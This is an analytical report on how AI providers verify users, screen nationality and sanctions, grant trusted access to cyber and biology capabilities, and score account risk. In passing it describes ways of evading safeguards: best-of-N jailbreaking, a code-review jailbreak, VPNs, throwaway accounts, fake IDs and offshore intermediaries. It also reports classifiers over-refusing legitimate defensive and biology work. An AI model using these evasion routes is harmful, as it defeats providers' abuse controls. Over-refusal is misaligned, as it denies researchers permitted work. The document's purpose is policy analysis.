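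OpenAI has also raised the tier required for reduced refusals on its strongest models. Daybreak Blue is enough for GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Daybreak Red. On the earlier GPT-6 Astra, Blue users get reduced refusals only if their organisation also has Red approval. The 92% completion rate that OpenAI measured for Astra under Daybreak Blue is therefore a poor guide to what an individual Blue user gets now.

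A Red organisation must get separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. By default, that model accepts API requests only from network addresses the organisation has registered, so a stolen key works only from those addresses.

In biology, OpenAI asks more about how the institution supervises its staff. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations that want to use its mainline models for life-science work. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. A brewery with a valid registration number would fail the mission requirement if it asked for help with dangerous viruses.

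Under the form's terms, the organisation confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. It must also cover the costs of third parties' claims if someone uses its credentials to break the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. These duties give the organisation a reason to watch its own staff, whom OpenAI has not checked individually.

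Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's dedicated life-science model, requires a separate application. OpenAI also sponsors access for trusted developers of biological defences through its Rosalind Biodefense initiative. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an older scheme for less restricted services is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

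Someone working alone therefore has more difficulty getting access for biology than for cybersecurity. An independent security researcher can apply for the lowest tier at either company, but OpenAI's biology form has no route for a scientist without an institution. This rule may exclude some good researchers, but it is easier to defend in biology than it would be in cybersecurity, where much useful work comes from individuals who find and report flaws.

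OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI uses them alongside other safeguards, which still refuse some requests from approved users.

### Clients, cloud platforms and resellers

Verification is most informative when the organisation that passes it is also the one that uses the model. This is not the case when a security firm works for clients, and even an honest firm may have a client who wants to attack someone else.

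Anthropic therefore treats work for customers as a separate permission. A firm first gains approval for internal use, then applies again for each service or product it offers. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. It accepts managed services, in which the firm's own staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work that staff have reviewed. It also accepts defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic may remove a firm from the programme for serving customers without approval.

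These rules keep a verified firm between the client and the model, but the firm still has to judge whether the client owns the system it wants tested. OpenAI bars customers from sharing Daybreak access with outsiders and directs firms that want to serve clients to a separate partner programme. If a customer secretly resells access, the provider sees only requests from an approved organisation and has to infer the resale from unusual volume or behaviour.

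Cloud platforms create a similar gap for legitimate customers. A company can use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which typically hold the contract and bill the customer. The model's developer may then know less about the customer than the cloud company does.

Anthropic closes part of this gap by making applicants link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and run a command that proves they administer the cloud account. It then approves that specific account, project or subscription. For similar reasons, customers who use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models, still need OpenAI's approval.

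Linking accounts connects a customer to a verified identity, but it doesn't give the developer the same view of the customer's conduct. Anthropic's programme normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Bedrock does not yet support, so Anthropic limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. A provider that can verify a customer but not investigate its behaviour must rely much more on the original check.

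### When genuine applicants fail

Developers began complaining about OpenAI's verification soon after its launch in April 2025. One forum user had a broken phone camera and could not use a computer's webcam. By the time the user tried again, the session had expired, and the button for requesting a new link returned the old one. Others reported the same fault with the link.

Another developer said in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* that Persona had rejected valid IDs because the applicant's face had aged over 12 years. The developer had sent company documents and several IDs to OpenAI's support team and reported getting no reply for weeks. A support team member later found that OpenAI had approved the organisation on 11 August.

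A genuine ID was not always enough to gain access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer reported that Persona had confirmed his ID on 8 August 2025, but OpenAI still refused access and gave no reason. OpenAI's support staff had explained in the other thread that an organisation with a valid ID could still fail if it tripped an "integrity flag". They said that trust in a customer depended partly on the account's age and billing record. A user who sees only "unable to verify" can't tell whether to take a better photo or dispute a judgement about the account.

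These anecdotes come from people who had problems, and successful applicants have little reason to post, so they show how verification can fail but not how often. OpenAI's support staff said in 2025 that they could make exceptions in rare cases. OpenAI now rules out manual overrides and says it can't give further details about a decision, though some applicants can retry or appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts, then offers a form for requesting help.

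The best evidence on error rates comes from *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the US General Services Administration (GSA). The study tested five commercial products on 3,991 people, who used their own phones to photograph their ID and take a selfie for each product, in random order. The researchers reviewed the attempts by hand to exclude fraud, so nearly every rejection was a mistake.

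The GSA studied whether these mistakes fell more heavily on some groups. It recruited participants from five racial and ethnic groups, aiming for equal numbers, according to GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*. The researchers estimated how far a group's rejection rate could differ from a product's average by chance, and called a product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside that margin. They identified the products only by animal names to keep them anonymous.

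| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander users, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black users and those with darker skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

Even the best product rejected about one genuine person in ten. A result inside the margin is also weak evidence of equal treatment. Badger, which rejected 14% overall, could have rejected 22% of one group without counting as inequitable. The group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 participants, and three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for that group.

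The rates don't transfer directly to an AI provider. Participants never learned whether they had passed, so they couldn't retake a bad photo, as applicants to Anthropic can. If 1,000 honest people each had a 10.5% chance of rejection per attempt and errors were independent, 105 would fail the first attempt and about 11 of them would fail the second. In practice, more may fail twice, because the same old photo or broken camera could cause both failures. The rates may also be too low, because the study counted only people who finished all five tests, which may have left out those who found the technology hardest to use. The study didn't name the products, so readers can't tell whether Persona's was among them.

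Fatima and colleagues did not report how often the products accepted fakes. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven document-checking systems in 2025, using genuine IDs from Maryland and California and fake ones from a government laboratory. Four systems rejected too many genuine IDs to meet the department's minimum standard, and five accepted too many fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of fakes.

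If each fake ID had an independent 13.8% chance of being accepted, an abuser would need about seven on average to get one through. Allowing many retries therefore helps abusers as well as honest people with blurry photos. A provider can reduce the benefit to abusers by allowing several photos of the same document but limiting the number of different documents.

Matching the selfie to the ID was more reliable in the same tests, with ten of 16 systems meeting the minimum standards. But Biometric Update reported that three systems failed to match genuine users more than half the time. When an impostor was demographically similar to the person on the ID, the median system's rate of false matches was 11 times higher. Only seven systems kept such errors to an acceptable level. The selfie therefore protects better against a randomly stolen passport than against one that an abuser has chosen because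 its holder resembles the person who will use it.

### Who should have to verify?

These error rates matter more as a provider verifies more people. It could check every API customer, only those who want the riskiest capabilities, or only those whose behaviour looks suspicious.

Checking every API customer would raise the cost of each abusive account, including those used for distillation, but most of the burden would fall on people who pose no danger. If a provider wrongly rejected 10.5% of 100,000 honest customers, about 10,500 would fail their first attempt. A large company can give the task to an administrator, but a developer working alone loses working time. One solo developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* responded to the new requirement by preparing alternatives to OpenAI.

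OpenAI's 2025 rollout had some of these effects, although it didn't cover every customer. According to the thread, unverified developers in the three lowest usage tiers couldn't use o3 and o4-mini through the API, while those in the top two lost only some features. A long record of spending could partly replace an ID, so the requirement affected small and new customers more. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew (2025) that the check was a "baby step" and that treating it as sufficient would create a false sense of security.

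Requiring verification only for the riskiest capabilities affects far fewer people. If 2,000 honest users applied, the same error rate would wrongly reject 210 at first. With fewer applications, the provider can also examine each one more closely, as Anthropic does for its higher tiers. The people who must apply are security professionals and biologists, many of whom do the work that the programmes are meant to support. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread about safeguards that blocked biology work, forum users and OpenAI staff directed researchers to the trusted access form.

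Small and independent applicants still do worst under this approach. A two-person testing firm founded six months ago could have skilled staff and satisfied clients, but without a recognised accreditation or CVE credit it would have to wait another six months to apply for Red Team Access. An independent researcher can't obtain that tier at all. Restricting verification to risky capabilities also leaves ordinary features available for scams and distillation, which may not require anything the provider considers dangerous.

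If a provider asks for ID only after suspicious behaviour, most honest customers never have to show one. An Anthropic spokesperson said in April 2026 that the company was using its new ID checks in a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). A check at this point may stop an impulsive novice, and it gives an honest user a chance to keep an account that the provider might otherwise suspend.

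Requesting ID only after an account raises suspicion does little against an abuser who can open another account. The abuser can use each account until the provider requests ID, then abandon it without having to buy a usable identity. This policy also concentrates errors on people who are already under suspicion. If a monitor flags 950 honest users, about 100 will fail their first check at a 10.5% error rate, and the provider may mistake a bad photo for further evidence of abuse.

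For most hosted models, it makes sense to verify people before they get the riskiest capabilities and to check others later if they behave suspiciously. Checking every customer would be easier to justify if ordinary access to a particular model carried a serious risk that open-weight models did not.

Under any of these approaches, applicants from countries with poor company records face an extra obstacle. A genuine company may be missing from a register or listed under an outdated name, and OpenAI requires an exact match. A sole trader may have no company registration and must apply as an individual, which rules out the higher tiers. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries, and OpenAI has a list of supported countries, but a valid passport can't make up for a missing company record. Providers could accept other evidence, such as contracts or references from established clients, as Anthropic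 already does for small testing firms. Such evidence takes longer to check than a registration number and is easier to fake if nobody contacts the client.

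## How are residency, nationality and sanctions screened?

A provider may refuse an applicant with genuine papers because of a link to a particular country. People often confuse four such links: where the user is now, where the user lives, the user's citizenship, and who owns the user's employer. Consider a Russian citizen who lives in Georgia and works there for a German-owned company. If a provider excludes users linked to Russia, only a citizenship rule would shut her out while she is in Georgia. A location rule would also shut her out while she visits her parents in Moscow.

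### What each signal can show

A provider can estimate where a user is from their network address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The check is cheap and automatic, but a virtual private network (VPN) routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, so someone in Moscow can appear to be in Amsterdam. The check can also make a user in a permitted country appear to be in a restricted one, for example when an employer routes all its staff's traffic through an office there.

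Residence is harder to establish. A billing address or phone number gives some evidence, but emigrants often keep their old number and bank account for years, and people who never left can borrow a relative's foreign card. On its help pages in 2025, Anthropic told customers with declined cards to check that their billing address was in a supported location and matched the card's country of origin. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude's account bans, reports that by October 2026 users could choose China as their billing region and saw an option to pay through UnionPay, a Chinese card network. Claude was still unavailable in mainland China. Both can be true if billing and location are checked separately, since a customer of a Chinese bank may live in Singapore.

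A passport shows citizenship, but a driving licence usually doesn't, because most countries issue licences to foreign residents. Anthropic accepts either document, so a user can pass its identity check without revealing their citizenship. Dual nationals can choose which passport to show.

To find out who owns an organisation, a provider has to consult company registers and shareholder records. These may list only the direct shareholder, which could be a holding company or a person acting for someone else.

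| Test | Main signals | Who may wrongly fail | Who may wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present location | Network address | An employee whose traffic runs through a foreign office | A user with a VPN |
| Residence | Billing address, phone number, residence permit | An emigrant with an old phone number and bank | Someone using a relative's foreign card |
| Citizenship | Passport, some identity cards | A dual national who shows the excluded passport | A dual national who shows the other one |
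| Employer's ownership | Company registers, shareholder records | A firm whose entry still names a former owner | A firm with a hidden owner |

### Supported countries

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the places they serve, and neither list includes Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. Anthropic limits Claude.ai to customers who are physically in a supported region, so its basic test is the customer's current location.

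The lists of supported countries exclude more places than the law requires. In June 2026, OpenAI's API list included 13 countries that were missing two months earlier from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, among them Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen. Both are American companies subject to the same US sanctions, so at least some of these exclusions must be Anthropic's own choice. A company may reasonably stay out of a country because of local regulation, security or the cost of support, but it can't then defend the exclusion as a legal duty.

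Some rules also require a more precise location than the country. OpenAI supports Ukraine "with certain exceptions", and US sanctions prohibit most dealings with Crimea and the Russian-held parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. If a user's network address identifies only the country, the provider can't use it to tell whether the user is in Kyiv or Crimea.

Business customers must apply the rules to their own users. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit customers and their end users to supported regions, and forbid customers to give access to anyone covered by US sanctions. A company that builds a tutoring app on Claude must therefore block students in Moscow, even though Anthropic may have no direct contact with them.

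A sanctions case against BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for merchants, shows how this arrangement can fail. BitPay screened the merchants but didn't check where their customers were, although it often had that information. In 2021 it agreed to pay the US Treasury $507,375 over 2,102 transactions with buyers in places such as Crimea, Iran and North Korea. An AI provider that receives end users' IP addresses and ignores them could face a similar complaint.

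Anthropic normally has to give business customers 30 days' notice before ending a contract when there has been no breach. It can end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service. It can also suspend customers it reasonably believes are breaking the supported-regions policy.

### Who owns the customer?

A location rule alone lets a company from an excluded country open a subsidiary elsewhere and sign up from there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) prohibited this, at least on paper, by excluding organisations controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the organisations operate. The rule covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

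Anthropic argued that such owners can face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. It also feared that they would use Claude's answers to train competing models. An executive put Anthropic's lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic, then worth $183 billion, could afford the loss, but a smaller provider might hesitate to impose the same rule.

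According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the rule bars companies registered in unsupported regions from using Claude, and also bars their staff who work abroad. Meduza compared the policy with the May version and found the two identical, although Russian media had presented it in November 2026 as a new ban.

Anthropic's concern about state pressure applies most clearly to companies. A programmer who has left Russia and works for a Dutch firm has no Russian employer that could order her to hand over data, though the Russian government could still threaten her relatives at home. The ownership rule is much easier to apply to a large corporate group with published accounts than to a start-up whose investors are private funds.

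### Sanctions lists and the 50% rule

Supported-country lists are mostly company policy, but sanctions are law. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people, companies and other entities that Americans may not do business with. It can fine a company for serving one of them, even unknowingly.

Under OFAC's 50% rule, sanctions also cover any unlisted entity in which listed parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Unlike Anthropic's rule, it counts a stake of exactly half, and it concerns owners on a sanctions list rather than owners from a particular country.

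OFAC applies its 50% ownership test at each level of a chain of companies, rather than multiplying percentages along the chain. If a listed person owns 60% of company A, and A owns 60% of company B, sanctions cover both companies, even though the person's economic share of B is only 36%. If the person owned 40% of A, the rule would cover neither company, even if A owned all of B. If two listed people each owned 25% of A, the rule would cover A again. A provider therefore has to trace every layer of ownership, and a small sale of shares can change the result.

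OFAC's rule depends on ownership, not control. A company would pass if a listed person ran it through a loyal manager but held only 49% of it, although OFAC advises caution with such companies because it may list them later.

### When a name matches

Screening starts by comparing a person's name with those on a sanctions list. A match doesn't prove identity, because many people share a name. Names from Russian, Arabic or Chinese can also have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so software looks for similar names as well as identical ones. A looser search finds more sanctioned people whose names are spelled differently, but it also flags more people who aren't on the list.

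Suppose that a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are on a sanctions list under their real names, and that one customer in 1,000 shares a name with someone else on the list. A name search flags all ten listed customers and about 1,000 others, so about 1% of the flagged customers are actually listed. If the provider also compares years of birth, and customers' ages are spread evenly over 50 years, about 20 false matches remain and a third of the flagged customers are listed. Comparing full dates of birth would remove nearly all the false matches. But the provider must first collect this information, and a listed person can lie about it unless the provider checks a document.

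In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court described what happens without this second step. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an alert for consumers who might be on OFAC's list. Its software compared only first and last names. In 2011, a California car dealer received an alert about Sergio Ramirez, who was not on the list, and refused to sell him a car.

He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had told, over about seven months, that their names were possible matches. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could seek damages over its failure to use reasonable procedures. The misleading alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, which the majority did not consider a concrete harm.

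The case was decided under a law about consumer reports, which probably doesn't apply to an AI company that screens its own customers, but the distinction is still useful. A false match does the customer little harm if an employee clears it before anyone acts on it, but it can interrupt the customer's work immediately if it leads to the account being closed.

OFAC's guidance on resolving a match is designed to catch such errors. The company first checks which list produced the match and whether both names belong to the same type of entity, such as a person or a ship. If only one part of a longer name matches, such as the surname, OFAC doesn't consider the match valid. Otherwise, the company compares the full list entry with what it knows about the customer, including address, nationality, passport number, and place and date of birth. If it knows too little, it should ask for more information.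 It should contact OFAC only if several details still match.

Name matching also misses people and companies. In 2019, Apple paid $466,912 to settle a case involving a Slovenian app developer on OFAC's sanctions list. Apple's software had failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in its records, with "SIS d.o.o.", the name on the list. Apple had also failed to screen the developer's owner, who was listed as an account administrator. An AI provider should therefore screen an organisation's representatives and owners as well as its name, and repeat the search when the list changes.

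### The foreign nationals directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which meant it had to apply a citizenship test. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the suspension included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Foreign users abroad, such as a German in Berlin, lost access even if they had passed every test on the supported-countries list.

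Under long-standing US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. These rules generally exempt permanent residents, but Anthropic described no such exception in the directive.

Anthropic probably could not have complied that evening without cutting off everyone. It had asked only a small number of users for identity documents, and some of those would have shown a driving licence rather than proof of citizenship. Many people also used the models through Anthropic's business customers rather than directly. A provider can apply a citizenship rule selectively only if it already holds citizenship records for nearly all its users.

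The directive gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards) that involved asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and concluded that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

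Two days later, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift the restriction, arguing that it took the best tools away from defenders without good reason (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had used export law for a purpose it was not designed for. William Wright, the head of a security firm, also opposed the ban, though he thought the government's reaction suggested that worries about jailbreaks were real.

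Even if the jailbreak was dangerous, citizenship was a poor way to decide who could use the model. An American criminal could use the same technique, while most of the foreigners who lost access had no harmful purpose. A nationality rule would make more sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services, but they could recruit an American with an account.

The government eased the restriction by approving particular users. The first of them regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for everyone. This order makes sense only if the government trusted known users more than it trusted the safeguards. Both models were available again by 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis.

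O'Brien reported that the government approved only about 20 customers for the first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI did not name them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees in Washington were choosing who got access without any law, process or oversight. A citizen or company could not know what the appointees required.

### A licence in all but name?

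An executive order from early June set out a framework that would let the government review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but it calls for tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

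In October, Conner also called the result a de facto licensing system. He asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

The argument for calling this licensing is that a company is free to refuse, but the government has already shown that it can use export controls to remove a model from the market within hours. The argument against is that the order requires no permit, and a company could challenge a directive in court. In practice, a developer with a launch date and large customers may prefer to cooperate.

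The directive may also lead providers to collect more information. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality. A provider that had asked all its users for passports could have kept serving Americans in June. Collecting passports would be an expensive precaution against a rare event, and it would give the provider a record of users' citizenship that it could use for other purposes.

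### Russian passport holders abroad

In October 2026, Claude users with Russian passports reported losing their accounts, including some who lived in countries that Anthropic supports. Users inside Russia had begun reporting blocks earlier, from 1 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). They included Roman Maresov, an e-commerce executive at the Russian technology company Yandex, and a customer who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Users in Russia were breaking a published rule, even if they had been paying customers for a long time.

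The later complaints are harder to explain because they came from people in countries that Anthropic supports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who used Claude for work. When he was asked to verify his identity, he uploaded his Russian passport, and Anthropic immediately blocked his account without explanation. It had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems.

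Anthropic's published policy restricts access by location and company ownership, and does not mention citizenship. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team wrote that automated systems had found many signals of a policy violation and that staff had reviewed those signals. The letter did not identify the violation.

Some users with Chinese passports passed the check, although China is also unsupported. This makes a uniform ban on citizens of unsupported countries unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a stricter practice for Russians. Passing was not always final. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* cites a user who reported being approved on 31 October, then facing a second review and having the account closed on 12 November.

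There are at least three explanations other than a nationality ban. Anthropic's systems may treat a passport as evidence of residence, which would fit Meduza's report that the ban affected people abroad who had no residence permit. Some users may work remotely for Russian companies, which the policy forbids. Others may have opened their accounts before emigrating. One version of Anthropic's help page lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification, so a person who signed up in Moscow through a VPN could lose the account years later in Tbilisi. In that case, the passport might have prompted staff to look at older records.

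Like the complaints on OpenAI's forum, these reports can't show how common the problem is. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that, by 30 October, Anthropic had not addressed the complaints and no independent evidence showed that nationality alone was the cause. EconoTimes reported that, by 12 November, Anthropic had released no totals for identity checks or closures. The company could settle the main question by stating whether citizenship plays any part in its decisions. If it doesn't, Anthropic could also tell emigrants which proof of residence it would accept.

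### Where discrimination law may apply

Many discrimination laws treat screening by nationality differently from screening by location. New Zealand's Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination in the supply of goods and services on grounds including nationality and citizenship. Britain's Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses from discriminating by national origin, citizenship or immigration status, though it protects only people within the state's jurisdiction. The European Union's directive on racial equality covers discrimination by ethnic origin but not by nationality.

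A rule that excludes everyone in Russia, including visiting Americans, does not directly discriminate by nationality, but closing a New Zealand resident's account because they hold a Russian passport might. A rule that doesn't mention citizenship can still cause legal problems if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, for example by treating a foreign phone number as grounds for a ban. British law allows such a rule if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

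A provider can most easily defend excluding a customer when the law requires it, as it does for a person on a sanctions list, and less easily when it chooses to go beyond the law. The June directive falls between these cases for customers abroad, because US law required the exclusion but a foreign court need not accept an American order as an excuse. These questions are largely untested for AI services, and a user would have to find out why the provider closed the account before challenging the decision.

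### Whom does screening stop?

The law requires providers to screen for sanctions, even if screening catches few dangerous people. Country and ownership rules that go beyond the law need a better justification. The strongest is that they force companies and agencies working for hostile governments to find an intermediary, which takes time and creates records that an investigator can follow. The rules also give the provider clear grounds to act once it discovers the real user, so it doesn't have to prove misuse.

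However, capable organisations can find intermediaries. According to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026), reports in mid-2026 described Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, reaching Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and Anthropic responded by tightening its detection. Individuals also get through. 袁 described a user who knew that Claude was unavailable in mainland China and at first wrote to it only in English to avoid notice. He kept his account for more than a year, until Anthropic closed it because its systems wrongly classified him as a child.

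A nationality ban catches honest emigrants much more easily than government agents, because the emigrants have no reason to hide their nationality. Suppose that 100,000 honest people with a certain passport live in supported countries, along with 20 people who work for the government that issued it. If half of the 20 can show another country's passport, the ban stops the other ten and excludes 10,000 honest people for each agent stopped. The ten agents who get through are probably the better equipped, and the people excluded may include some who left because they opposed the government.

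Dual nationals face a similar problem, since an applicant who shows both passports gives a provider more reason for suspicion than one who hides the less welcome passport. Citizenship is therefore weak evidence against an individual, though it can justify asking for proof of residence or details of an employer. Ownership is stronger evidence about an organisation, especially one that wants offensive cybersecurity tools or help with dangerous biology. Few enough organisations apply for these that the provider can trace their owners by hand, and this is where a hidden owner could do the most damage.

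## How does a persistent risk history work?

Someone's earlier requests may give some indication of what they intend to do with a model, which a passport or company record can't show. A provider that keeps a persistent risk history can summarise it as a number, called a risk score, and act when the score passes a threshold.

### What the providers disclose

OpenAI has published the most detail. According to its GPT-5.6 system card, an account that reaches a set level of biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk may go to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. OpenAI can also act against dual-use work, which has both harmful and legitimate purposes, if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. In cybersecurity, that pattern could be repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for flaws on a large scale. In biology, it could be repeated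 attempts to get practical instructions that OpenAI's policy forbids.

Between stricter blocking and suspension, OpenAI can also invite the user to apply for trusted access, or withdraw the account's access to frontier capabilities in biology or cybersecurity. The thresholds vary between products and change over time.

With GPT-6 Astra, a risk history also affects which requests the model will answer. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for cybersecurity, which rules out most of the dual-use requests that the standard boundary allows. It applies the stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk, and its monitors read more context for these accounts.

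According to a help page OpenAI published in July 2026, if an account had recently sent many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI could run an extra check on every request it sent to the larger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could lead to checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks were temporary, but new risky activity extended them. A user who didn't want to wait could retry the request with Luna, a faster and less capable model.

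OpenAI had earlier expected to rely less on accounts' records. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it sent suspicious traffic to an older model, and affected accounts could regain access to the new one by joining the trusted access programme. Joining might not suit everyone, so the company planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. By July it was using both kinds of check.

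Anthropic has a similar measure for repeat violators, which *Our Approach to User Safety* calls "enhanced safety filters". These make its detection more sensitive for a particular user, and the company may remove them after a period with few or no violations. According to *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole API account, and repeated violations can lead to a ban.

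Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cybersecurity safeguards that work on conversations. A probe screens the model's internal activity for signs of cybersecurity work, and a separate classifier then helps decide whether to block the conversation. The description of these safeguards doesn't include a score for accounts.

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default so that it can look for patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Each variation may look harmless or odd by itself, but the method is obvious when they are viewed together.

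Neither company publishes the weight it gives each signal, its thresholds, or how often it restricts honest users' accounts by mistake, so outsiders can't judge how accurate these histories are. They can still work out how any such score is likely to behave.

### A simple score

The following score is illustrative, and neither company is known to use it. Suppose there is one abuser for every 10,000 honest users, so the prior odds that a user is an abuser, before any evidence, are 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that a monitor flags 40% of abusers and 2% of honest users in any given week. An abuser is then 20 times as likely as an honest user to be flagged, and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. The provider multiplies the odds by 20 for each flag.

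One flag raises the odds to 20 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%. Two flags raise the probability to 4%, three to 44% and four to 94%. A single flag is therefore a poor reason to ban anyone, since about 499 of every 500 users with one flag would be honest.

Multiplication also magnifies any error in the ratio. If abusers were only ten times as likely as other users to trigger a flag, four flags would give a 50% probability that the user is an abuser, instead of 94%. A provider can't measure the ratio directly, because the only abusers it knows about are those it has caught.

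Old flags should count for less, because people change jobs and accounts change hands. The provider could halve each flag's weight every 90 days. Four flags from the same week would then give a probability of 94% at first, 4% after 90 days and 0.2% after 180.

### Why repeated flags may add little

Multiplying the odds works only if each flag adds new evidence. Flags on the same person often don't, because the same habit or job causes all of them. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's cybersecurity classifier reacted to ordinary defensive tasks, such as assessing a known flaw in a program's components or reviewing how a system stores its passwords and keys. An engineer who does this work every day could collect four flags in a week without giving any more reason for suspicion.

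Suppose that the 10,000 honest users include 50 security professionals whom the monitor flags as often as it flags abusers, in 40% of weeks. It flags the other 9,950 in 1.8% of weeks, so the average for honest users is still 2%. The first flag is as informative as before, but the later ones are not:

| Weeks with a flag | Probability of abuse if every flag is new evidence | Probability with 50 security professionals |
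|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 44% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 94% | 2.0% |

By the fourth week, nearly everyone with a full set of flags is either an abuser or a security professional, and there are 50 professionals for each abuser. More flags of the same kind can't separate the two groups. A provider that banned people at this point because its formula gave 94% would wrongly ban about 50 people for each abuser it caught.

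The simplest remedy is to count repeated flags on similar work as one flag. A provider can also look for other kinds of evidence, such as a stolen payment card or a sign that the user doesn't own the system under test, and combine safeguards that make different mistakes. In biology, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests separately from training its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together. A refusal and a classifier flag are then stronger evidence than two flags from the same classifier, although an honest question about a dangerous virus could still trigger both.

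Trusted access helps by identifying the defenders. If 45 of the 50 professionals in the example verify themselves and the provider judges them separately, the probability that an unverified user with four flags is abusing the model rises from 2% to about 17%. This makes flags on unverified users more useful, but it also makes the five professionals who didn't or couldn't verify look more suspicious.

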